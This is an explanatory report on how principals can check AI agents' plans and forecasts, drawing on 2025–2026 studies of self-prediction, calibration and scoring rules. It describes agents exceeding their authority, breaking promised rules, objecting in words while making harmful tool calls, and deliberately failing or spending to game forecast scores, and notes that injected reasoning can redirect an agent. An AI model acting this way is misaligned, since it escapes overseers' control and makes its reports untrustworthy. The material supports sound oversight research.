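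Agents may also comply out of habit. Devstral-small mostly followed the standard sequence without being told to, and it kept reproducing bugs before fixing them even when the plan put the fix first. A principal can best check whether an agent follows plans by looking at the entries where the plan differs from what the agent would normally do.

### Weighting departures by consequence

Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal rather than something to maximize, because some departures help and others do harm. For example, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran a project's existing tests when the plan hadn't asked for it, which was good practice but lowered their fidelity scores. The formula treats an unrequested test the same as an unrequested move of the payments service.

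One remedy is to give each possible departure a weight before the week starts. Reading a file might have a weight of 0, moving an ordinary service 1, and touching an unlisted service that handles money 50. With these weights, the migration agent's fidelity is 10/60 instead of 10/11, and its combined score falls from 0.83 to 0.47. The score of the agent that moved all ten services and the payments service falls from 0.97 to 0.55, below that of the agent that only postponed two services.

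The weights should reflect the harm a departure could have caused. If they depend on the outcome, an agent that moves the payments service without losing any transactions gets no penalty, and the principal learns about the risk only when something goes wrong. Setting the weights in advance also stops the principal from choosing them afterwards to suit a verdict. Nobody can list every action an agent might add to its plan, so unlisted actions need a default weight, which should be high if the agent can't undo the action.

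Omissions need weights too. Suppose the migration plan has an eleventh entry, a backup, and the agent skips it but does everything else in order. The unweighted score is 0.94. Without the backup, an ordinary fault could cause a permanent loss, so skipping it should count for far more than postponing a service.

Even with good weights, a single total doesn't show how an agent departed from its plan. An agent that moved only three of the ten services, in order, and touched nothing else would score 0.45, about the same as the 0.47 above. The principal should respond differently to this agent, which was slow, than to the earlier one, which exceeded its authority. It is better to report breaches of a limit separately and use the weighted score only for the remaining departures.

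### Predicting one's own conduct

A principal might try to find out in advance which departures are likely by asking the agent, for example, how often it would skip a backup when running late. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can answer questions like this. They measured how often models did certain things in different situations and asked the models to predict those rates. One of the nine tests measured how often a model gives in when a user objects to its correct answer to an exam question, which varies by exam subject.

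The researchers then correlated predicted and measured rates, so that 1 would mean the predictions tracked the measured rates perfectly and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
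| The model on "capable AI agents in general", from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped. Asking the model about itself worked about as well as asking the generic question, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly know how AI assistants tend to behave and have little special knowledge of their own tendencies.

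Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change their predictions on six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour. Models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and the difference was 9 points when they could see the exact questions. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned. It is consistent with their finding that some models denied they would ever misbehave.

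The study's three leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not describe themselves measurably more accurately than smaller models did, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement. This comparison used four tests with text answers only. On the tests that involved acting as an agent, several of the leading models behaved almost the same way in every situation, which left too little variation to predict.

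Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned four models, or trained them further, on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour. A developer who trained a migration agent on its past departures could have the same problem, and would have to measure the new version's departures again.

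Earlier experiments look more favourable to self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts did better than other models trained to predict those same answers. But predicting the answer to a single prompt is different from knowing how often one does something across many situations. In work by Laine and colleagues, cited in the same paper, models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would apply in a given case.

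### Predictions, promises and plans

A correlation of 0.04 shows that a model can't predict in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. A model that predicts a rate of zero everywhere gets no credit on this measure, even if it rarely misbehaves. These results therefore don't mean that an agent's plan is nearly worthless.

A plan also differs from a prediction because it can affect what happens. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested made their predictions separately from the behaviour itself, whereas an agent can consult its plan while it works, for example to check which service comes after the fourth. A plan for a known task also depends on facts that the agent can look up without knowing its own character, such as the names of the services and what each one needs to run. In the agent tests, by contrast, the models had to predict how a long interaction would go after seeing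 only its opening.

Some entries in a filing are closer to self-predictions, though. "Leave the payments service alone" and "ask before exceeding the budget" are promises about what the agent will do under pressures it may not foresee. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports a test of such promises. Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agents about their commitment to the rules, and every agent expressed strong commitment every time. Under pressure, the agents broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. The agents nearly always kept their promises, but because the promises were all alike, they couldn't be used to predict which runs would break the rules. A more specific question might have been a better predictor, but the researchers didn't try one.

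A promise in a filing still makes a breach easy to identify, but it isn't a good reason to let the agent keep the password to the payments service.

### Knowing and doing

An agent may also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The researchers estimated the model's "beliefs" about its position, the key and the door by training small classifiers on its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the value of the best move, given the estimated beliefs, minus the value of the move the model made. The gap is zero if the model acts on what it appears to know.

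Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The gap shrank even though the classifiers identified the model's position less accurately after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore seemed to make the model's moves more consistent with its information without making that information more precise. These figures need some caution because the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from, and the two sets of values were fitted separately.

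In another part of the experiment, which doesn't depend on the inferred values, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. Before that it often changed, but the model's answers to questions about its surroundings switched between right and wrong only 14 times across 682 such changes. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

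A small model in a toy world is weak evidence about a migration agent, but *Lumen-bench* (2026) found a similar mismatch in models that could use software tools. In half of its 272 harmful tool calls, Llama 4 Scout refused or objected in words while making the call, so a principal who read only its words would have missed them. The same mismatch appeared in only about 1% of GPT-4.1's 97 harmful calls. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no harmful calls in the test, so the mismatch could not be measured for them. Another model did the labelling, so the exact rates are uncertain.

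### When the same agent plans and acts

An agent that writes its own plan knows what it can do, but it may not use the plan when it does the work. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to a model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if its original preference was weak, and in 62.5% of cases if it was very strong. This fits with the benefit of repeating the plan, but it also means that a stray instruction in a log file could make the agent depart from its plan. The agent should therefore reread the frozen copy from Monday.

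The agent is also a poor choice to predict its own departures. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model the record of its own past behaviour, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what it did. A separate model's predictions from the same record had a correlation of 0.28. A principal could similarly give a second model the agent's earlier plans and logs and ask which of Monday's entries the agent is likely to skip or exceed. If the agent has skipped the backup in three of its last ten weeks, the principal can have other software make it this week.

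## Can agents forecast their own results?

An agent may be able to predict whether it can finish a migration even if it can't predict how often it skips backups, because finishing depends largely on the job. Before it files a forecast, it can count the services, read their configuration files and look for known faults. Researchers have asked coding agents for forecasts of this kind and compared them with what happened.

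### Forecasts of success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks required changing 107 lines of code on average, and a run took up to about 15 minutes. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, the second agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. After the work, it could also see the finished fix. In another version, it had to look for bugs in the fix before estimating.

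| Average probability of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Estimates were far off more often for tasks that failed than for tasks that succeeded. Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62% were at least 0.7, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 0.3.

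All nine sets of estimates in the table had worse Brier scores (0.26 to 0.77) than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time, so a principal would have done better to ignore them.

The estimates made before the work, like those an agent files on Monday, tended to be slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made afterwards. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. After reading a fix that looked sound, it estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

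Telling the agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident but more than doubled the cost. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether or not the fix worked, so they were less inflated but no better at separating working fixes from failed ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further when the fix had failed, though the sample is too small to be sure.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

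Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may be less overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small models with leading ones on tasks in a computer terminal, measures overconfidence more exactly. Each model reads only the task instruction and gives five estimates of its chance of success, and the researchers compare the average with its success rate over repeated attempts. The repetition is necessary because one outcome can't show whether 0.8 was the right probability for a task. A developer could test an agent this way on a simulated migration, although the firm's real one happens only once.

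Skill at forecasting world events is a weak guide to how well an agent forecasts its own results. ForecastBench's questions are about events that the forecaster doesn't control and that other people often write about. Whether a migration finishes by Friday depends on how well one agent handles faults in one firm's systems. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test their models on world events, so their results don't show how closely the two skills are related. A principal should still ask for the agent's record of forecasting its own work, whatever its rank on such a benchmark.

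### What past records can correct

Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual outcomes, to correct the estimates GPT gave after doing the work. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT was instructed to look for bugs. They don't describe testing the curve on a separate set of tasks, so the error on new tasks would probably be higher.

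Rescaling can't improve GPT's discrimination, which stays at 0.58. The corrected estimates would mostly lie near 35%, so the principal would learn how often the agent succeeds but very little about which tasks it will fail.

For example, suppose two agents each forecast their results on 100 jobs. Both give half the jobs a 0.9 probability of success and the other half 0.6, and both succeed at 40 jobs.

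| | Succeeded when it said 0.9 | Succeeded when it said 0.6 | Brier score as stated | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.295 | 0.15 |
| Agent B | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.385 | 0.24 |

Both agents are overconfident by 35 percentage points on average. From the record, the principal learns to treat Agent A's forecast of 0.9 as 0.7 and its forecast of 0.6 as 0.1. The principal learns to treat both of Agent B's forecasts as 0.4.

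Suppose a success is worth $1,000 and a failure costs $1,000. If future jobs resemble past ones, the principal can gain $20,000 on every 50 jobs to which Agent A gives 0.9 by authorizing only those jobs. Agent B's forecasts don't identify any jobs worth authorizing. Authorizing all 100 would lose $20,000, so the best choice is to authorize none.

Correcting an agent's forecasts also needs a long enough record of its past jobs. If an agent's true success rate is 35%, its observed rate over 20 jobs could easily be anywhere from 15% to 55%. With a record that short, the principal could lower a 70% forecast to 20% or to 50% with equal justification.

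### Learning from failures

The agent could also correct itself if it saw its own record. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in the second of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. In the first, models estimated their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

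The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row. A contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and the model stated its probability of success before accepting or declining. It could see its earlier contracts and their results, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

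Across 512 such series, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were earning much more by the ninth contract than at the first. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The models that improved became only slightly better at telling the tasks apart. They mainly became more selective, which raised their profit because they already had some ability to rank the tasks. Agent B, which cannot rank them at all, would earn nothing from these contracts however few it accepted.

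After nine contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. But the models' decisions were nearly always consistent with their stated probabilities, so their bad decisions came mostly from bad forecasts. This is encouraging for check-ins because it suggests that the probability an agent files is related to how it acts.

If the agent adjusts its forecasts to its own record, the principal must not correct the same error twice. Suppose an agent used to forecast a 0.8 chance of success when its true success rate was 0.5, and it now forecasts 0.6 after seeing its failures. A principal who still subtracts 0.3 will read this as 0.3 and may refuse a job worth doing. The principal should base the correction only on forecasts the agent made with the same information about its past.

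### Updates during the work

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's amended forecast on Wednesday is better than its Monday forecast, even though the agent has seen half the week by then.

Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success when a run was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and the other two models' estimates also fell. But the estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a falling estimate was nearly useless as a warning of failure.

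Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in their third experiment, where ten models worked on 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and gave an estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence in the tasks they would solve, which improved their discrimination at first. Later they also slowly gained confidence in the tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at this than models that didn't.

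The two studies used different models and tasks. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge the unfinished work, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing it. In either case, a principal should give little weight to a forecast amendment from 0.8 to 0.5 that is based only on the agent's impression of how things are going. A fault in the host's records is a much better reason to revise the forecast.

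### Training an agent to forecast

Developers could also reward a model for accurate forecasts during training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is now well out of date. At each step, the model stated the probability that it would complete the whole task. Part of its reward was one minus the Brier score of that probability against the final outcome.

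Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs in ALFWorld, in the text-based games of TextWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the area under the ROC curve:

| | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with their effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
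| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that used only how far the run had gone and how much the model had written did better than the trained model. Long runs fail more often, so an agent can look perceptive just by becoming more pessimistic as time passes. Anyone could be pessimistic about a migration with seven services left at hour 39. The last column shows that the trained model had also learned something beyond this pattern. The WebShop figures are less certain than the others because they are based on only about 20 successful cases.

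Hathidara then trained the model on ALFWorld tasks with four versions of the reward. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the model's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Discrimination over the first three steps also improved, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The model still solved about 20% of the tasks, so there is no sign that it had learned to fail to match its lower forecasts.

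This improvement came from the model recognizing which tasks it would fail. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to test whether the model could also tell a good attempt from a bad one. Hathidara chose this measure and the criterion in advance, and none of the four versions met the criterion. Each comparison had between 7 and 13 tasks, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, the model got better at distinguishing attempts in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole run. Hathidara also couldn't separate the effect of the accuracy reward from that of the model stating its confidence more reliably.

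Knowing which jobs the agent tends to fail is enough for the principal to decide on Monday which ones to authorize. By Wednesday, the principal wants to know whether this particular migration is going badly, and Hathidara's training helped much less with that.

### Time and cost

A principal also needs to know how long the work will take and what it will cost. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three more recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, which ranged from exam questions to automated research. The agents then did the tasks in separate runs without a time limit.

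| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Average overestimate | 1.3 times | 3 times | 1.4 times |

Sol had the largest errors, but they may be the easiest to correct. Its forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual times and were about three times too high, so dividing them by three could remove much of the error. Fable's forecasts, divided by 1.3, would still typically be off by at least a factor of two, because many of them were too low to begin with. Some of that remaining error may come from chance variation in the runs, which no agent could have predicted.

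Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, had found larger errors with earlier models. Across 68 tasks, the models overestimated their own time by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. They also did poorly at predicting which of two tasks would take longer when the tasks' apparent complexity was misleading. GPT-5 was right about only 18% of such pairs. This suggests the models judged time by how hard a task sounded.

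Working for a set time is a different skill from forecasting. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Astra how long to work, it typically missed by a factor of only 1.18. In 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, Astra appeared to finish and then slept to fill the time. An agent could use the same method to make a forecast of its own runtime come true.

Agents tend to overestimate how long they will take, but they underestimate their running costs. Providers bill for model use by the token, a short piece of text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect each of 500 bug-fixing tasks and forecast how many tokens they would use. All eight forecast too few, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. The models especially underestimated how much text they would have to read, which accumulates because an agent's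 whole history goes back into the model at every round.

Even an excellent forecaster would struggle to predict running costs, because token use varies between runs of the same task. When the same model did the same task four times, the run with the highest token use took about twice as many tokens as the lowest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. A filing should therefore give a range for running costs, which will often need to be wide. Forecasting can also be expensive. For two older Claude models, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself, whereas for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

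Bai and colleagues think such forecasts are still good enough to flag expensive jobs, for which the principal could require approval. *TokenCast* (2026) proposes that a separate program, rather than the agent, predict the remaining token use from the record of the run so far and update the prediction as the work proceeds. The principal could use this prediction as a baseline for the agent's forecasts.

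Since the errors in time and running costs go in opposite directions, a single discount for optimism can't correct both. The principal needs a separate record for each kind of forecast. The migration's $5,100 bill also needs its own record, because it depends on the host's prices and what the agent bought as well as how much text the model processed.

### Side effects

A principal may most need a forecast of what else an action will affect. If the agent moves the customer database to a new host, for instance, the database may work there while the payments service that depends on it stops.

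*Software World Models* (2026) sets up a test for this kind of forecast. Before a change is made to a program, the forecaster predicts which components it will affect. The prediction is then scored against the effects that appear when the software runs. The changed code passes its own tests by design, so any damage shows up only in other components that rely on it.

An agent could forecast outages by assigning a probability to every service that might fail during the week, including those it doesn't intend to touch. The uptime monitor would then show which ones failed. If the agent gives the payments service a 0.01 probability of failing and doesn't mention the database, the principal can ask on Monday whether it has checked for a dependency between the two.

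Giving the agent a simulator may not be enough to improve such forecasts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines agents that could simulate an action's consequences before taking it. Many were reluctant to do so, even when it would have helped them predict the outcome. Those that did often simulated only one outcome or overrode the result with overconfident reasoning. A principal with a working copy of the firm's systems should therefore run the risky steps there directly and compare the results with the agent's forecast.

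## Does scoring distort forecasts and conduct?

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty applies to forecasters who can't affect the outcome, such as weather forecasters, so it doesn't cover an agent forecasting its own work. A migration agent that gives itself a 10% chance of finishing by Friday, for example, can guarantee a good score by stopping work.

Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from mathematics and economics. Results from these fields show which behaviour earns the best score, but not what a given language model will do. Unlike a factory manager, an agent has no bonus to spend, so a score can affect its behaviour only if a developer trains or selects agents by it, or if the agent knows about the score and tries to do well.

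### Easy targets

If the principal counts only whether the agent met its target, an agent that expects to move ten services does better to promise eight. Soviet planners had this problem with factory managers, whose bonuses depended on meeting targets the planners set. Managers therefore tried to convince the planners that their factories could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and made the bonus depend on the choice. Weitzman (1976) worked out what a manager would do under the reform in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

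The planners first announce a tentative target T₀, a tentative bonus B₀ and three rates, α, β and γ. The manager then names a target T, which changes the planned bonus by β for each unit above or below T₀. Once the factory has produced its output y, the manager receives

B₀ + β(T − T₀) + α(y − T) if y is at least T, and

B₀ + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − y) if y is less than T.

The scheme works only if α < β < γ. Suppose the rates are 1, 2 and 4, and a principal offers an agent a tentative target of eight services and a bonus of 20 points. An agent that knows it can move exactly ten gets 24 points if it forecasts ten, 22 if it forecasts eight, and 20 if it forecasts twelve.

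An agent that isn't sure what it can do has to weigh two risks. Raising the target by one service adds 2 points to the planned bonus. If the agent reaches the higher target, it loses the 1 point it would have received for overshooting the lower one, so it gains 1 overall. If it falls short, it pays a penalty of 4 and loses 2 overall. It should therefore keep raising the target until the chance of meeting it falls to

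(γ − β) / (γ − α) = (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 2/3.

That leaves a one-in-three chance of missing the target. The target is now a kind of forecast, because anyone who knows the rates can tell how confident the agent is of meeting it. The principal can also set the rates to make targets more cautious or more ambitious. Weitzman suggests that β should reflect the value of a unit that the manager promised, α the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ the loss from an unexpected shortfall. If customers are relying on the migration, γ should be high, and the agent will promise less.

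Extra effort changes the calculation. If a manager can make up a shortfall with effort that feels as bad as losing 3 points per unit, that is better than taking the penalty of 4, so 3 replaces 4 in the formula. The manager then names a target that the factory would reach only half the time with ordinary effort, and makes up the difference whenever it falls short. The manager is making the forecast come true, and the planners welcome this.

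Weitzman assumes that the factory's mix of products is fixed, but an agent that promises "ten services" can pick the ten easiest. This is one reason for the filing to name the services. He also leaves open how well the scheme would work in practice. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding it, and planners weren't always sure how strictly to apply it when something unforeseen happened.

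The scheme also doesn't fully solve a problem that arises when planners base new targets on past results. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. Suppose an agent on a ten-week job gains a point for each service it moves above its target and loses one for each below. Its target is always the most it has moved in a week. If it moves one extra service in the first week and then returns to its usual pace, it gains one point and loses nine. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, describe the conventional wisdom that managers respond by producing less than they could. The 1971 reform reduced the problem by fixing the figures for five years at a time. A principal could fix them for the whole migration, or base them on how other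 agents did at similar jobs.

In the early 2000s, the economist Michael Jensen argued that companies should stop tying pay to budget targets. When a bonus depends on reaching a threshold, he wrote, managers understate what they can do while negotiating the budget, and later shift sales or costs between periods to reach it. He proposed pay that rises in a straight line with results and does not depend on the target. A threshold creates similar incentives for an agent that gets ten points for moving ten services in a week and none for moving nine. If it has moved only six by Thursday night, it has no reason to hurry, and if it reaches ten on Wednesday, it has a reason to save the eleventh for next week.

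Weitzman considered dropping targets but objected that other people need to know in advance what a factory will produce. The accounts department waiting for its software to move also needs advance notice. But dropping targets is compatible with meeting this need if the agent files a forecast for others to plan around and the principal leaves it out of the reward.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

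A forecast can affect the result even if the agent does nothing more. If an agent gives a migration a 0.9 chance of finishing on time, the firm may tell customers to expect it and lend an engineer to help. If the agent says 0.3, the firm may give the engineer other work.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that can change the probability of the event they predict. If the forecaster says p, the event then has probability f(p). A forecast is honest if p equals f(p), so that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They assume that the forecaster knows f and wants only the best expected score. They show that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is honest but another scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring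 forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at the very edge of the range.

One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Readers react to the prediction, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the AI forecasts 0.1, its expected Brier loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it forecasts a certain run, the probability of a run rises to 0.946 and its expected loss is 0.054, the lowest possible. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore forecast a certain run and very probably cause one, although a forecast of 0.1 would have given the bank a 90% chance of avoiding it.

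Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for a simpler case. The event has probability q before anyone forecasts it, and the forecast p pulls that probability a share s of the way towards itself. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is

p = q + s(2q − 1) / (2 − 4s),

as long as s is below 0.5. If the result is above 1 or below 0, the best forecast is 1 or 0. Suppose a migration has a 0.7 chance of finishing on time. If s is 0.2, the agent does best by saying 0.77, and the exaggeration is mild. If s is 0.4, it does best by claiming certainty, which raises the real chance only to 0.82. With the same s and a harder job that has a 0.3 chance, it does best by saying 0, and the real chance falls to 0.18. So the agent gains by talking up jobs that will probably succeed and talking down the rest.

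Auditing the forecasts helps only partly. Chan assumes that an auditor is more likely to catch a larger misstatement, and that a forecaster who is caught pays a penalty. In the example, an audit that adds 2 to the formula's denominator lowers the forecast from 1 to 0.77, but no finite penalty lowers it to 0.7. Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying entirely on the audit. This removes the incentive to distort, but it requires the auditor to have some way of knowing the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

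Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes, to see how large the distortion might be. The best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of five numbers. For yes-or-no events, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as the principal likes, but the stakes must then vary enormously. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. For events with more than two outcomes, they proved that no scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes.

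Changing the training method is more promising. The developer can hold the probability of the event fixed while improving the forecast, then measure the probability again and repeat. The model is never rewarded for moving the event towards its forecast, and under suitable conditions it settles on an honest forecast. But this method does not favour good outcomes over bad ones. In the bank example, a model that starts with a forecast below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9.

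Sometimes an agent has no honest forecast to file, because filing any forecast would change the outcome and make the forecast wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. An agent can avoid this problem by forecasting the result of each response separately. The migration agent could file a 0.9 chance of success if the firm lends an engineer and 0.6 if it doesn't. Both figures can be correct if the forecast affects the migration only through the decision about the engineer.

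### Actions chosen to make a forecast come true

The agent's own actions usually affect its results much more than the firm's reaction does. Suppose it believes it has a 0.7 chance of moving all ten services. If it forecasts 0.7 and tries to move them all, its expected Brier loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it forecasts 0 and deliberately leaves one service where it is, its loss is 0. An agent scored only on Brier loss therefore does better by making sure it fails than by attempting a task it would probably complete.

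Ranges create the same temptation on a smaller scale. The low end of the agent's spending range was $3,400. If it has spent only $3,000 by Friday afternoon, it faces an interval-score penalty of ten times the shortfall, or 4,000 points. It can avoid the penalty by buying $400 of computing capacity that nobody needs.

An obvious correction is to reward success as well as accuracy. Let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, let p be the forecast, and let k be the weight on accuracy. The reward is then

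y − k(p − y)².

If the true chance of success is q and the agent forecasts it honestly, the expected reward is

q − kq(1 − q) = (1 − k)q + kq².

When k is between 0 and 1, neither term falls as q rises, so a higher chance of success is never worse for the agent. When k is above 1, the expected reward is negative for any q between 0 and (k − 1)/k. The agent can get 0 by failing on purpose and forecasting it, so it prefers certain failure to any such task. For k = 2, the limit is 0.5:

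| True chance of success | Expected reward, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether training would produce deliberate failure also depends on how the model learns. With k = 2, the expected reward falls as the success rate q rises to 0.25, then increases. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would do better to fail every time, but a small improvement would also raise its expected reward, so training in small steps might never lead it to failure. It would be more likely to give up on tasks where its success rate starts below 25%.

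Even k = 1 affects the agent's priorities. Raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.15 adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.18. An agent with limited time will put its effort into jobs that are already nearly certain. The guarantee for k up to 1 also assumes that all successes are worth the same. Suppose one job is worth 2 points with a 0.5 chance of success, and another is worth 1 point with a 0.9 chance. The principal should prefer the first, which has an expected value of 1 against 0.9. But the accuracy term subtracts 0.25 from the first job and only 0.09 from the second, so the agent prefers the second, by 0.81 to 0.75.

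Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model with this reward at k = 1. They prove that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct, together with its true probability of being correct. They also note that the logarithmic score would not guarantee this, because its penalty has no upper limit. For example, with a weight of 1 on the logarithmic score, a task with a 0.5 chance of success has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the reward of 0 for failing with certainty and forecasting it.

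The model was Qwen2.5-7B, as in Hathidara's experiments. They trained one version on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed, and another on mathematics problems. They compared each with a version trained in the ordinary way, with a reward only for correct answers:

| Test questions | Correct, ordinary training | Correct, with the accuracy term | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, with the accuracy term |
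|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other sets, after training on combining facts | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model became much better calibrated and gave about as many correct answers as before, which is what the theory predicts for k = 1. But because the model had nothing to gain by answering wrongly, the experiment doesn't show what would happen at k = 2. Damani and colleagues say that earlier methods that reward only calibration may teach models, especially larger ones, to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, but they didn't test this.

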